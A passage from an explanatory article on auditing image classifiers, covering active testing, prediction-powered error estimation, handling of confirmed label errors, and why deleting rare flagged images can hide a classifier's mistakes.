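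Ideally, reviewers would select images in proportion to their true losses, and a single check would then give the exact error rate. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues use a second model, called a surrogate. To estimate accuracy, they select each image with a probability proportional to 1 minus the surrogate's probability for the predicted class.

Active testing with an ensemble as the surrogate needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Selecting images by the audited classifier's own uncertainty was less reliable. For a network trained on only 250 clothing images, selecting by its entropy gave a worse estimate than random sampling.

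The weighted method is risky partly because it can give confident errors a very low chance of selection. If a fox on a sofa has one hundredth of the average chance, it will usually be missing from the sample, and the estimate will be too low. If it is selected, it counts as much as 100 ordinary errors. Kossen and colleagues therefore give every image a minimum chance. As *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out, random sampling and the weighted method are both right on average, so the weighted method can only be better if its estimates vary less.

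That advantage can disappear. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that random sampling beat the original method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, probably because their surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Their own method also uses labels predicted by another model, CLIP. In its simplest form, reviewers check images chosen at random. If CLIP's labels imply an error rate of 6% over all images, but the true error rate on the checked images is 2.5 percentage points lower than CLIP's labels imply for those images, the corrected estimate is 3.5%. CLIP's mistakes don't bias this estimate, because the human checks correct for them.

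With up to 500 labels, the new method was more accurate than random sampling on both datasets, except that one version only matched it on Tiny-ImageNet. Its confidence intervals are guaranteed only as the number of checks grows large. For a few hundred checks with very few errors, two random samples and a Clopper–Pearson bound are simpler and safer.

### What to do with a confirmed problem

If the recorded label is wrong, as for the cat labelled "fox", reviewers should correct it. If they reviewed only conflicts between labels and predictions, they should not use the corrected dataset to measure accuracy. Those corrections can remove apparent errors but not add any, because reviewers never see wrong labels that match wrong predictions. The weighted estimate avoids this problem.

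If an image shows objects from several classes, the dataset can accept several labels. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on such images than on others when only the ImageNet label counted as correct. The gap almost disappeared when a label for any object in the image counted. Choosing a single "main" label often doesn't solve the problem, because for 650 of 2,156 such images, most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one.

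Reviewers can exclude an image if it doesn't belong in the dataset, such as a plush toy in a collection for counting live animals. If many excluded images show the same thing, adding a class for it may be more useful.

A wrong prediction on a correctly labelled image, such as the fox in a living room, may belong to a failure region, which the auditor can confirm with fresh data. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 12 of 40 new pictures of indoor foxes, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its error rate for such pictures is about 18%, far above the overall rate of 3.9%. The usual remedy is then to collect more training images from the region. The auditor should keep some of the new pictures out of training to test whether the retrained classifier has improved.

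The model can also abstain and leave the decision to a person. If it abstained on all 1,000 flagged predictions in the example, about 90 errors would remain among 9,000 predictions, a rate of 1%. But people would have to classify 1,000 images, about 700 of which the model had classified correctly. Abstaining does not catch confident errors that no score flags.

### Why deleting rare images can backfire

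The scores also flag valid but rare images, so deleting every flagged image is quicker than reviewing them but would remove some valid data. To find label errors in collections of Arabic-script handwriting, Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) ranked the lines by how badly a network's reading matched the recorded text. Up to 90% of the 50 highest-ranked lines had real errors, but correctly labelled lines that were hard to read could also rank high, so the researchers had people verify the flagged lines.

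Suppose a training set has 1,000 correctly labelled images of foxes, 40 of them taken indoors. The scores flag 20 of the indoor images, because the foxes in them resemble cats, and 30 of the other 960. Deleting all 50 removes half of the indoor images but about 3% of the others. The retrained classifier has fewer indoor foxes to learn from, so its errors on them may increase.

Deleting images from the test set can hide the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the set has 100 fox images, and the classifier mislabels 8 of the 10 taken indoors and 5 of the other 90. Its error rate on foxes is 13%. If a script deletes the 8 misclassified indoor images as suspected label errors, the rate falls to 5 in 92, or 5.4%, and the classifier appears to make no mistakes on indoor foxes.

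In the head scans, the classifier recognised only 1 of 13 epidural haemorrhages, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, and labelled 11 as the neighbouring subdural type. Görge and colleagues suggest that the shortage of epidural cases in the training data was a major reason, although they did not retrain the classifier to test this. Radiologists also disagreed about some of these cases, so they would probably appear on a list of suspected label errors, but deleting them would have made the shortage worse.

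Before deleting anything, an auditor can compare the share of images that each known group would lose. If the deletion would remove 50% of the indoor fox images and 3% of the other fox images, someone should look at the indoor ones first.
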